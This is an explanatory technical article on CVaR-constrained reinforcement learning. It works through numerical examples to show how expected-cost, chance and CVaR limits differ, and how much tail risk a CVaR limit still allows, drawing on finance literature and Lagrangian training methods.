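# CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning and the Tail Losses It Leaves Open

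## What is a CVaR constraint, and how does it differ from a limit on the average cost?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss, or cost, over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10% or 1%. Many writers on finance call it expected shortfall. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act, a CVaR constraint requires the program to earn as much reward as it can while keeping this average below a set limit. Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the average cost over all runs, which a program can satisfy even if one run in ten goes badly wrong.

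### Policies, costs and the constrained problem

A policy is a rule for choosing an action at each time step based on the current state (for a robot, its position and the obstacles around it). The policy often assigns probabilities to the possible actions and picks one at random. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One full run of the task is an episode. The starting state, the environment's response and the policy's choice of action can all be random, so the same policy can earn different total rewards in different episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to raise the average total reward.

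Safety is measured by another number, the cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe how cost is assigned in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks common in this research. In its navigation tasks, the robot incurs cost at every step on which it commits a violation. In its locomotion tasks, it incurs a cost of one for every step above a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and in their experiments its total cost should not exceed 25.

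A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and train on the difference, but would then have to choose in advance how heavily to weigh safety against performance. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) regard that choice as problematic in most cases and keep the two signals separate. A problem with separate signals is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting states and a cost limit, d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

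Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. The standard CMDP problem is

> maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E[·] is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The condition E[C] ≤ d is the expected-cost constraint. (Training algorithms often work with discounted sums, in which later steps count for less.)

The usual way to train under such a constraint is a Lagrangian method. It merges the two goals into one quantity,

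> L = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d),

and adjusts two things at once. The policy changes so as to raise L. The weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is above d and falls, though never below zero, while the average cost is under d. A policy that costs too much therefore faces a growing penalty until it becomes safer, and once it has room to spare the penalty shrinks and reward counts for more. With neural networks this is a search procedure and no guarantee: Tetteh and Fleming point out that the trained policy may still miss the mean limit.

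To improve a policy step by step, the algorithm also needs to estimate an action's later effects. It uses a critic, a learned model that takes a state and an action and predicts the total future reward or cost. The method that Yang and colleagues start from has a reward critic and a safety critic for cost. The safety critic predicts only the mean future cost, not the whole distribution as a distributional critic would.

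This scheme accounts for safety only through the gap between average cost and d. Two policies with the same average cost therefore lead to the same update to λ, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. Yang and colleagues observe that, given two policies that both meet the limit on average cost, the optimiser will choose the one with higher reward even if its costs vary far more.

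Their example is a two-step task with a cost limit of 1.95. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit. But with probability 0.81 it moves twice, and its cost of 2 exceeds the limit. The excess is only 0.05, so the example mainly shows how often individual episodes can exceed a limit that the average satisfies. Violations that are rare but large are more worrying for safety.

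### One policy under three limits

Tetteh and Fleming give a simple example. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100 each. The limit d is 25. The average cost is 10, so the policy easily meets the expected-cost constraint, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

One response is to limit the probability of such episodes. Choose a tail level alpha (α in formulas), the share of episodes that may go over, and require

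> P(C > d) ≤ α.

Engineers call this a chance constraint. It has an equivalent form in terms of value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest cost that the policy exceeds with probability at most alpha:

> VaR_α(C) = the smallest η such that P(C > η) ≤ α.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) states that the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ α holds exactly when VaR_α(C) ≤ d. In the example with alpha at 0.1, the probability of exceeding 25 is exactly 0.1, so the policy just meets the constraint. Its VaR is 0 because the cost exceeds zero in no more than 10% of episodes. An eleventh bad episode would violate the chance constraint. But raising the cost of the ten bad episodes from 100 to 240 would violate neither the chance constraint nor a limit of 25 on the average cost, because the VaR would still be 0 and the mean would be 24.

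CVaR closes that gap by averaging over the bad episodes instead of counting them. Let F⁻¹(u) be the cost at quantile u, meaning the smallest cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Then

> CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

and the CVaR constraint is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. The integral sums the costs in the worst fraction alpha, and the division by alpha turns the sum into an average. From a sample of 100 episodes with alpha at 0.1, one sorts the costs and averages the ten largest. In the example that gives 100, four times the limit.

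| Constraint | Requirement, with d = 25 and alpha = 0.1 | Value in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | 10 | yes |
| VaR (chance) | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1, or VaR ≤ 25 | probability 0.1, VaR 0 | yes, at the boundary |
| CVaR | CVaR ≤ 25 | 100 | no |

Whether a policy satisfies the CVaR constraint can depend on alpha. At alpha = 1 the worst fraction includes every episode, so CVaR is the mean and the constraint is the same as the expected-cost constraint. As alpha shrinks towards zero, CVaR rises towards the worst possible cost. In the example it is 10 at alpha = 1, 25 at alpha = 0.4 (where the policy would just pass), 50 at alpha = 0.2, and 100 at alpha = 0.1 and below. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that, in general, CVaR never decreases as alpha shrinks and changes continuously with alpha. VaR can jump, as it does in the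 example, where it goes from 0 to 100 as soon as alpha drops below 0.1.

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same alpha, so a policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. The CVaR limit applies to the average over the worst episodes, so individual episodes can still exceed it.

A common shorter definition of CVaR, the average of all costs at or above the VaR, E[C | C ≥ VaR], gives the wrong value in examples like this one. It matches the full definition when costs vary continuously. When many episodes share the same cost, it may not, because the episodes at or above the VaR can make up more than a fraction alpha of the total, as Acerbi and Tasche pointed out in *Expected Shortfall* (2001). In the example, the VaR is 0 and all 100 episodes cost at least 0, so the short formula gives the plain mean, 10, and a policy with a true CVaR of 100 would pass a limit of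 25. Yang and colleagues use the short formula, but this doesn't affect their calculations because they model future cost with a normal distribution, which is continuous. Costs that count unsafe steps are whole numbers, however, so ties are to be expected, especially at zero, and anyone computing CVaR from recorded episodes needs the integral or the sorted average.

### A formula that an optimiser can use

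The integral definition is awkward for training. It asks for the quantiles of a cost distribution that shifts every time the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found an equivalent expression that avoids the quantiles:

> CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / α }.

Here η is a trial threshold, and (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which the cost C exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

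The minimum falls at the VaR, and a look at the slope shows why. Raise η by a small amount. The first term goes up by that amount. The second goes down, because every episode above the threshold now has a slightly smaller excess, and those episodes have probability P(C > η). The net slope is

> 1 − P(C > η) / α.

The slope is negative while more than a fraction alpha of the episodes have costs above η, so raising η lowers the expression until fewer than a fraction alpha do, when the slope turns positive. The minimum is where the probability of exceeding η falls to alpha, which is the definition of VaR. At that threshold, the expression equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst fraction alpha of episodes, which is the tail average.

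In the worked example, more than one η minimizes the expression, because exactly 10% of the episodes lie above every threshold from 0 up to 100. The expression equals 0 + 10/0.1 = 100 at η = 0, 50 + 5/0.1 = 100 at η = 50, and 100 + 0 = 100 at η = 100. Outside that range it is larger: 190 at η = −10, and 120 at η = 120. The minimum value, 100, is the correct CVaR, and the smallest η that reaches it, 0, is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that both results hold in general when a range of η gives the minimum, assuming for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses.

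Several things make this form convenient:

- It needs only an average. With n sampled episodes of costs C₁ to Cₙ, one replaces the expectation by the sum of the excesses (Cᵢ − η)⁺ divided by n.
- As a function of η it is convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl, so a search for the best threshold cannot get stuck in a false minimum.
- One can search over the policy and η together. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising over both at once gives the same result as computing the CVaR of each candidate and then picking the lowest. The VaR comes out as a by-product.
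- It suits a constraint as well as an objective. CVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when *some* η brings the expression down to d or less, so an algorithm can carry η along as one more adjustable number.

In a portfolio problem, the loss is a linear function of the holdings, so the joint search over holdings and threshold is also convex, and linear programming solves the sampled version. In reinforcement learning, the cost of an episode is not a convex function of a neural network's weights. The formula is still exact for any given policy, but the search is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

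### From banks to robots

Finance turned to CVaR after two complaints about VaR, which banks and their regulators had made their standard measure. The first was that VaR ignores how large the losses beyond the threshold are. Acerbi and Tasche pointed out that VaR is the *smallest* loss among the worst cases, while a risk manager presumably wants to know the loss to expect in them. The second complaint was about how VaR combines risks. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of costs, the properties are: a position that never costs more than another should not have the higher risk; doubling every cost should double the risk; adding a fixed cost should add that amount to the risk; and the risk of two positions together should not exceed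 the sum of their separate risks. VaR lacks the last property, called subadditivity.

For example, suppose two robots work independently, and each has an 8% chance of an episode that costs 100 and otherwise has no cost. At alpha = 0.1, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one has a bad episode is about 15%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 106 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR, under the careful definition, is coherent for every distribution with a finite average loss, including discrete ones. The Basel III accord adopted expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) as its primary measure of market risk, where earlier accords had used versions of VaR.

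Tetteh and Fleming cite Tamar and colleagues (2015) and Chow and colleagues (2018) as early uses of CVaR as a risk criterion in reinforcement learning. In 2021, Yang and colleagues introduced worst-case soft actor-critic, an algorithm that constrains the CVaR of accumulated cost. Tangri and Calliess write that most research on tail risk in the field now defaults to CVaR constraints or optimises CVaR directly.

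Reinforcement learning uses CVaR for somewhat different reasons than finance does. A single robot with a single cost signal has no portfolio to diversify, so subadditivity probably matters less than CVaR's other two advantages, its sensitivity to the size of bad losses and a formula that works with samples. Tangri and Calliess consider the natural requirement to be a chance constraint, which bounds the probability of a failure such as a broken component or a margin call, and treat CVaR as one cautious way to enforce it. Bounding the probability of failure is reasonable when all failures are about equally bad, but much less so when some are a hundred times worse than others.

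### What alpha means

Notation varies between papers, so alpha is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues and Tetteh and Fleming use alpha for the share of worst outcomes, so alpha = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Other writers use alpha for the confidence level, so the worst 10% is alpha = 0.9. Rockafellar and Uryasev use beta for the confidence level and alpha for the threshold, which is η in the formulas above. Tangri and Calliess use epsilon for the tail share. Acerbi and Tasche use alpha for the tail share but call it the "confidence level".

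From here on, alpha means the tail share, so a CVaR at 95% confidence has alpha = 0.05. Confusing the tail share with the confidence level can reverse the safety verdict. In the worked example, CVaR is 100 at a tail share of 0.1, which exceeds the limit of 25, but about 11 at a tail share of 0.9, which is well within it.

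## What does meeting the constraint guarantee, and what does it leave unlimited?

Suppose a policy meets the constraint CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, the cost distribution is estimated without error, and cost is never negative. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the constraint then puts fairly tight limits on cost in ordinary and moderately bad episodes. For very bad episodes, it limits only the product of a cost's probability and its size, so the policy can still have a small chance of an enormous cost.

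### What follows from the limit

The most costly fraction α of a policy's episodes has an average cost of CVaR_α(C), so it contributes α·CVaR_α(C) to the average over all episodes. The constraint limits that contribution to at most αd. With α = 0.05 and d = 25, the worst 5% of episodes can add at most 1.25 to the mean. Most of the bounds below come from considering how unevenly that 1.25 could be distributed among those episodes.

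Take the mean first. Outside the worst fraction, no episode costs more than the VaR, which is never above the CVaR. Adding the two groups gives

> E[C] ≤ αd + (1 − α)·VaR_α(C) ≤ d.

A CVaR constraint is at least as strict as an expected-cost constraint with the same limit. If the limit is 25, a policy that costs exactly 25 in every episode has a CVaR of 25 and meets the constraint. Its mean cost is also 25, so the constraint cannot guarantee a lower mean.

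The chance constraint also follows, because the VaR is never above the CVaR:

> P(C > d) ≤ α.

The true probability of exceeding d can be much lower than alpha, because the constraint also depends on how far the bad episodes overshoot. It directly bounds the *buffered* probability of exceedance, which is the share of episodes, counted from the worst, whose average cost is d. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) credits Rockafellar and Royset with the idea of using this quantity in place of the plain probability. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) explains that it is the inverse of CVaR, since CVaR is the average cost for a fixed share of worst episodes and the buffered probability is the share for a fixed average. Borderline cases aside, CVaR_α(C) ≤ d means that the buffered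 probability of reaching d is at most alpha. This is stricter than necessary for a designer who cares only about the plain probability, but another convex measure wouldn't avoid the problem, because CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, according to *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022).

Now consider costs well above the limit. Pick a cost t greater than d, and let p be the probability that an episode costs t or more. These episodes all belong to the worst fraction, since p is at most alpha. They contribute at least p·t to the mean. The rest of the worst fraction contributes at least zero, and the total is at most αd. Therefore

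> P(C ≥ t) ≤ αd / t, for t > d.

With the same numbers, at most 1.25% of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most 0.125% can have one of 1,000 or more. One episode in a million can have a cost as high as 1,250,000.

The same accounting limits the average at a deeper tail level beta, smaller than alpha. The worst fraction beta lies inside the worst fraction alpha, so its contribution β·CVaR_β(C) cannot exceed αd, and

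> CVaR_β(C) ≤ (α/β)·d.

A limit of 25 on the worst 5% thus allows an average of 125 over the worst 1%, and 1,250 over the worst 0.1%.

This last bound assumes that the rest of the worst fraction costs nothing. In fact those episodes cost at least the VaR. Putting that in gives

> α·CVaR_α(C) ≥ β·CVaR_β(C) + (α − β)·VaR_α(C),

and, after rearranging,

> CVaR_β(C) ≤ VaR_α(C) + (α/β)·(CVaR_α(C) − VaR_α(C)).

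This bound multiplies only the gap between CVaR and VaR by α/β. If a policy has a VaR of 20 and a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.05, its CVaR at β = 0.001 is at most 20 + 50 × 5 = 270, compared with 1,250 under the simpler bound. If VaR and CVaR are both 25, CVaR at any smaller level cannot exceed 25. No tighter bound is possible from VaR and CVaR alone, because a policy reaches this one if its loss equals the VaR in most episodes and a single much larger amount with probability β.

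The sharper bound gives no improvement for a policy that incurs zero cost in at least 95% of its episodes, because the policy's VaR is 0 and the two bounds are then the same. The whole 1.25 remains available for a disaster.

If costs can be negative, as when a gain counts as a negative loss in finance, the limits on the mean and on P(C > d) still hold, and so does the sharper bound. The two bounds that assume costs are never below zero no longer hold.

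### Policies A and B

Two policies show how large a loss the constraint still allows. Policy A has a loss of 25 with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise. Policy B has a loss of 1,250,000 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| VaR at alpha = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at alpha = 0.05 | 25 | 25 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 25 | 125 |
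| CVaR at 0.001 | 25 | 1,250 |
| CVaR at 0.000001 | 25 | 1,250,000 |

Policies A and B both have a CVaR of exactly 25 at alpha = 0.05, which is the limit. A's cost never exceeds 25. B has the highest CVaR that the constraint permits at every smaller alpha down to one in a million.

Raising alpha doesn't distinguish the two policies. Both have a CVaR of 12.5 at alpha = 0.1, and at alpha = 1 both have a CVaR equal to their mean loss, 1.25. Lowering alpha to 0.01 rules out B, but a policy that loses 250,000 with probability one in a million would still meet the constraint. Cutting alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 divides the largest permitted loss at that probability by five.

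Whether B is worse than A depends on what the cost represents. Over many millions of episodes, both policies incur about the same total cost, so an operator who can absorb any single loss and cares only about the total has no reason to prefer A. That reasoning fails when one loss can end the enterprise or when a person suffers the loss. People who ask for a tail constraint usually have such losses in mind.

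In the benchmark locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, cost counts the steps above a speed limit, so a 1,000-step episode can have a cost of at most 1,000. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is at most 25 at alpha = 0.1. A robot that speeds on all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 400, and never otherwise, meets this criterion, with a mean cost of 2.5 and a CVaR of exactly 25. The 1,000 maximum limits the recorded cost but not the harm, because a step far above the speed limit counts the same as a step slightly above it.

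### An ordinary average, inside the tail

The bound P(C ≥ t) ≤ αd/t has the same form as Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t. Setting m = αd gives the CVaR bound. Far out in the tail, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.05 therefore guarantees only what an expected-cost limit of 1.25 would. The bounds on deeper tail averages also match, because a mean of at most 1.25 limits CVaR_β(C) to 1.25/β.

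In fact the CVaR constraint lies between two expected-cost constraints:

> E[C] ≤ αd implies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, which implies E[C] ≤ d.

The first step holds because the worst fraction of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean. If a policy has no cost in 95% of its episodes, the VaR is 0 and all the cost falls in the worst fraction. E[C] then equals α·CVaR_α(C), so the CVaR constraint is equivalent to limiting the mean cost to 1.25.

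A CVaR limit of 25 allows routine costs that a mean limit of 1.25 rules out. For example, a policy that costs 20 in every episode has a CVaR of 20 and meets the CVaR limit, although its mean is far above 1.25. Compared with a mean limit of 25, the CVaR limit cuts the permitted probability of any very large cost by a factor of 20. This reduction is the main benefit of switching to CVaR, and it is substantial, but it is only a constant factor. The permitted probability of a cost of at least t still shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, as it does under a limit on the mean.

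The reason is that CVaR averages the costs of the worst fraction of episodes with equal weight. Within that tail, halving the probability of a bad outcome offsets doubling its cost. At alpha = 0.05, raising a one-in-a-million cost by 1,000,000 adds 20 to the CVaR, and so does raising a one-in-a-hundred cost by 100, provided that both outcomes are already in the worst 5%. If an operator considers the first change worse, CVaR at this alpha doesn't reflect that preference. Measures that give extra weight to the largest costs, or that set separate limits at several tail levels, do distinguish A from B.

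### How much depends on the shape of the tail

Policy B is an extreme case, built to reach the bound. In real cost distributions, bad outcomes usually vary in size, and the remaining exposure depends on how quickly costs become less likely as they get larger.

The normal distribution has a very thin tail. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, give its CVaR in closed form. In terms of the tail share, it is

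> CVaR_α(C) = μ + σ·φ(z)/α,

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, φ the standard normal density and z the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability alpha. At alpha = 0.1, the CVaR lies 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. At 0.001, it lies 3.367 above. Going from the worst tenth to the worst thousandth therefore doesn't quite double the distance from the mean.

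A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. Above some minimum cost m, the probability of exceeding t falls as a power of t:

> P(C > t) = (m/t)^k.

The exponent k is the index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Setting the probability equal to alpha gives a VaR of m·α^(−1/k). Averaging the quantiles beyond that point multiplies it by k/(k − 1), provided that k is above 1 (otherwise the mean is infinite). *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) collects such formulas for the Pareto and about ten other families. Since the factor k/(k − 1) is the same at every tail level, it cancels when one level is divided by another:

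> CVaR_β(C) / CVaR_α(C) = (α/β)^(1/k).

When the tail probability falls from α = 0.1 to β = 0.001, α/β is 100. CVaR then rises by a factor of 10 if the tail index is 2, and by a factor of about 46 if it is 1.2. As the index approaches 1, the factor approaches 100, the general upper bound α/β.

The table applies this to four policies, each with a CVaR of exactly 25 at alpha = 0.1. The normal distribution also requires a mean, which is 15 here. A normal cost can be negative, but with these numbers it rarely is.

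| Distribution of episode cost | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 | 25 | 34 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 7.9 | 25 | 250 |
| Pareto, index 1.2 | 3.7 | 25 | 1,160 |
| 2,500 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 2,500 |

Mean cost falls with each row, while the losses deep in the tail grow. Anyone comparing these policies on mean cost and CVaR at 0.1 would rank the policy in the last row best.

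Keeping CVaR at or below 25 may limit losses in the worst thousandth of episodes tightly or very loosely, depending on the shape of the tail, which the constraint does not specify. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical ceiling on the cost, a very large number of recorded episodes, or an assumption. Yang and colleagues model future cost with a normal distribution, which is the assumption in the first row.

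Even two normal losses with the same CVaR can have different tails, though the differences are modest. Burzoni, Munari and Wang compare a normal loss with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125 to one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at alpha = 0.01, but at alpha = 0.0025 their CVaRs are about 1.39 and 1.55. The three authors write that expected shortfall "does not distinguish across different tail behaviors with the same mean".

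### When the probabilities are wrong

Everything so far takes the cost distribution as known. In practice a designer trains a policy in a simulator or on past data, and the real environment may produce bad outcomes more often. CVaR offers some protection here, because it can also be written as the average cost under altered probabilities:

> CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of E[ξC], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

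The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imagined adversary chooses these weights to make the average cost as high as possible, but can't make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the model. The adversary starts with the most costly outcomes and multiplies their probabilities by 1/α. Once these outcomes cover a fraction α of the original probability, their new probabilities add up to one, so all other outcomes get zero. The result is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

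Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to sequential decisions. Their adversary alters the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the alterations multiply along each trajectory. They prove that CVaR at tail level α equals the highest average cost the adversary can cause while that product stays at or below 1/α on every trajectory. This limit keeps the adversary from making the worst happen at every step. At α = 0.05, the product can be at most 20. The adversary could use the whole factor at a single step, say by making a skid 20 times as likely at one corner, or it could double the probability at four steps, for a factor of 16, but not at a fifth. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the limit allows an increase of only about 0.3% per step.

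If a policy meets CVaR ≤ 25 at alpha = 0.05 in the simulator, and no trajectory is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then the policy's real *average* cost is at most 25. This bound also holds for Policy B, whose average cost is 25 if its disaster has a true probability of 20 in a million.

The guarantee covers the real average cost but not the real CVaR. If B's disaster is ten times as likely as modelled, the average cost is 12.5, which is within the limit, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 250. A designer can also divide the protection between model error and tail risk. If real probabilities are at most four times the modelled ones, raising them by a further factor of up to 5 stays within the total factor of 20, so the real CVaR at α = 0.2 is at most 25. In general, if real probabilities are at most k times the modelled ones, the limit holds for the real CVaR at kα.

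The protection has three limits. First, the true probability of an outcome may exceed the modelled one by more than a factor of 20. If B's disaster really has a probability of one in 10,000, which is 100 times the modelled value, the average cost is 125. Such an error is easy to make for rare events, because a designer may have no recorded instance from which to estimate the probability. Second, the model may omit an outcome altogether. A probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so the CVaR computed from a simulator without ice does not account for accidents on ice, whatever alpha is. Third, the model may understate how much an outcome costs. The adversary changes only probabilities, so the reweighting argument does not protect against a collision that costs ten times what the designer wrote down.

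Errors that are small in absolute terms can therefore matter more than the factor of 20 suggests. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), on planning when the agent observes its state only in part, proves a bound for this case. Let Y be the modelled cost and X the real one, and suppose that for every threshold z the real probability of exceeding z is at most ε above the modelled one. If alpha is greater than ε, then

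> CVaR_α(X) ≤ (ε/α)·M + (1 − ε/α)·CVaR_(α−ε)(Y),

where M is the largest possible cost. If alpha is ε or less, the only remaining bound is M itself.

The bound loosens quickly as the error grows. Policy A has a CVaR of 25 in the simulator and a maximum cost of 1,000, as in the locomotion tasks. With alpha at 0.05 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 25 = 220. A real distribution can reach this bound if one episode in a hundred costs 1,000 and the next four worst cost 25 each, which averages 220 over the worst five. With an error of 0.05, the bound is 1,000, the most that any policy could cost. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) likewise calls the bound trivial once the error reaches alpha. A designer who picks a very small alpha to guard against rare disasters therefore needs a model whose error is smaller than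 alpha across the whole tail, or the computed CVaR guarantees nothing beyond the physical maximum.

### What the finance literature found

Economists noticed the gap soon after CVaR came into use as a remedy for the failings of VaR. Around 2002, Yamai and Yoshiba at the Bank of Japan published a series of comparisons of the two measures. In *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress*, they define "tail risk" as a defect that a risk measure has when it ranks two portfolios wrongly because it underestimates the risk of the one with the fatter tail and the larger potential loss. They show that CVaR can have this defect too.

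Their example uses two portfolios with the same expected payoff of 97.05. In 99% of cases, neither loses more than about 2. In the remaining 1%, the first portfolio loses 47.05, while the second loses either 7.05 (0.457% of all cases) or 77.05 (0.543%). At alpha = 0.01, the first has a CVaR of 47.05 and the second has a CVaR of 45.05. CVaR therefore ranks the second portfolio as safer, although an investor who fears extreme losses would call it riskier.

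CVaR fails to separate policies A and B, but here it could push an optimiser towards the larger loss, because a CVaR limit of 46 would reject the 47 portfolio and accept the 77 portfolio. The two CVaRs are equal at alpha = 0.0095, and the 77 portfolio has the higher CVaR at any smaller alpha, so lowering alpha from 1% to 0.9% reverses the ranking.

Yamai and Yoshiba work out when CVaR gives the wrong ranking for losses whose tails follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the shape that extreme value theory predicts for losses beyond a high threshold. Such a tail has a scale, which measures how spread out the losses are, and a tail index, which measures how fat the tail is. (Their tail index is the reciprocal of the Pareto index above, so a larger value means a fatter tail.) CVaR gives the wrong ranking only if the thin-tailed loss has a sufficiently larger scale, which makes it look worse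 at moderate depths. For tail indices of 0.1 and 0.5, with the generalised Pareto shape covering the worst 10% of losses, the scale must be about 1.9 times as large for CVaR to give the wrong ranking at alpha = 0.05, compared with about 1.15 times for VaR. At alpha = 0.01, the ratios are about 2.7 for CVaR and 1.7 for VaR.

They also simulated portfolios of two assets, with a million draws per case, and varied the dependence between the assets' extreme losses. When both assets had the same distribution, CVaR ranked the cases correctly except when the tails were very fat, at a tail index of 0.75. VaR at alpha = 0.05 ranked them incorrectly at tail indices of 0.25 and above. This agrees with their companion paper, *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)* (2002), which concludes that CVaR is free of tail risk under more lenient conditions than VaR. In a summary of the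 series, *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002), they judge CVaR superior to VaR on every property they considered except the stability of its estimates.

Yamai and Yoshiba fitted tails to daily exchange rates against the dollar from November 1993 to October 2001, for 3 industrialised countries and 18 emerging economies. The emerging economies, above all in Asia and South America, had fatter tails but often smaller scales, a combination that can make both measures understate risk. At alpha = 0.01, CVaR was lower for Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan, Chile, Colombia and Peru than for Japan, and VaR was lower for ten emerging economies than for Japan. The estimates of tail fatness, and therefore the claim that those six currencies were riskier than the yen, should be treated with some caution because each fit uses only the worst 1% to 10% of roughly 2,000 trading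 days, or between 20 and 200 days per currency.

Yamai and Yoshiba advise against letting any single measure dominate risk management. They don't recommend abandoning CVaR, but they do recommend monitoring the fatness of the tail separately.

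## How is a policy trained to meet the constraint from sampled episodes?

The most direct way to enforce a CVaR limit is to run the current policy for a batch of whole episodes, add up the cost of each, and change the policy so that the highest-cost episodes become less likely. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula makes this possible by turning CVaR into an average that can be estimated from a batch. The main difficulty is that only about αN of the N episodes in a batch affect the cost side of the update. Training therefore gets harder as α shrinks, but a designer needs a small α to limit severe losses.

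### Three updates

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, extended the Lagrangian method to CVaR. In their version a single cost plays both roles: the policy minimises its mean while keeping its CVaR within the limit. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave the constraint its own cost. With a reward in place of their first cost, the problem is to maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, and the formula gives the Lagrangian

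> L = E[R] − λ ( η + E[(C − η)⁺]/α − d ).

The algorithm adjusts the weights θ of the policy, the threshold η and the multiplier λ. In each iteration it runs N episodes, with rewards Rᵢ and costs Cᵢ. Let gᵢ be the change in the weights that makes the actions of episode i more likely (formally, the gradient of their log-probability, summed over the steps). With step sizes a, b and h, the updates are

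> η ← η − a·λ·(1 − m/(αN)), where m is the number of episodes with Cᵢ ≥ η
>
> θ ← θ + b·(1/N)·Σ [ Rᵢ − (λ/α)·(Cᵢ − η)⁺ ]·gᵢ
>
> λ ← λ + h·( η + Σ (Cᵢ − η)⁺/(αN) − d ).

The threshold η rises while more than αN episodes have a cost of at least η and falls while fewer do, so it settles near the VaR. The policy update subtracts a penalty of λ/α times any cost above η from each episode's reward Rᵢ. With α = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and η = 20, an episode with a cost of 60 has a penalty of 0.2/0.1 × 40 = 80, and an episode with a cost of 15 has none. At α = 0.001, the first episode's penalty would be 8,000 for the same excess over η.

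The multiplier λ works as it does for a limit on the mean, except that it responds to the estimated CVaR. An inaccurate threshold η does limited harm because the true CVaR is the minimum of the expression over η. Sampling noise aside, any other threshold gives an overestimate, which pushes λ up.

### Why the updates run at different speeds

Each update assumes that the others have nearly converged. The threshold is the VaR of a particular policy, so it has to track the policy as it changes. The policy update needs a fairly stable multiplier λ, because λ sets the penalty per unit of excess cost. The multiplier should respond to the CVaR of a policy that has already adapted to the current penalty. Otherwise, λ may keep rising even though the current penalty would soon have been enough.

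Chow and colleagues therefore update the threshold fastest and the multiplier slowest. The step sizes for the threshold (a), the policy (b) and the multiplier (h) all shrink over time, with h/b and b/a both going to zero. At iteration k, a designer could use a = k^(−0.6), b = k^(−0.8) and h = 1/k. After 10,000 iterations, the threshold's step size is about 6 times the policy's and 40 times the multiplier's. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out.

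Under these conditions, Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a maximum episode length, a policy that varies smoothly with its weights, and at least one policy that meets the constraint with some margin. They first show that the noisy updates follow a smooth path in continuous time, then that this path converges to a local saddle point of L. At such a point, no small change in θ and η raises L for the given λ, and no other λ lowers L. The second condition means the policy must meet the constraint, because otherwise raising λ would lower L.

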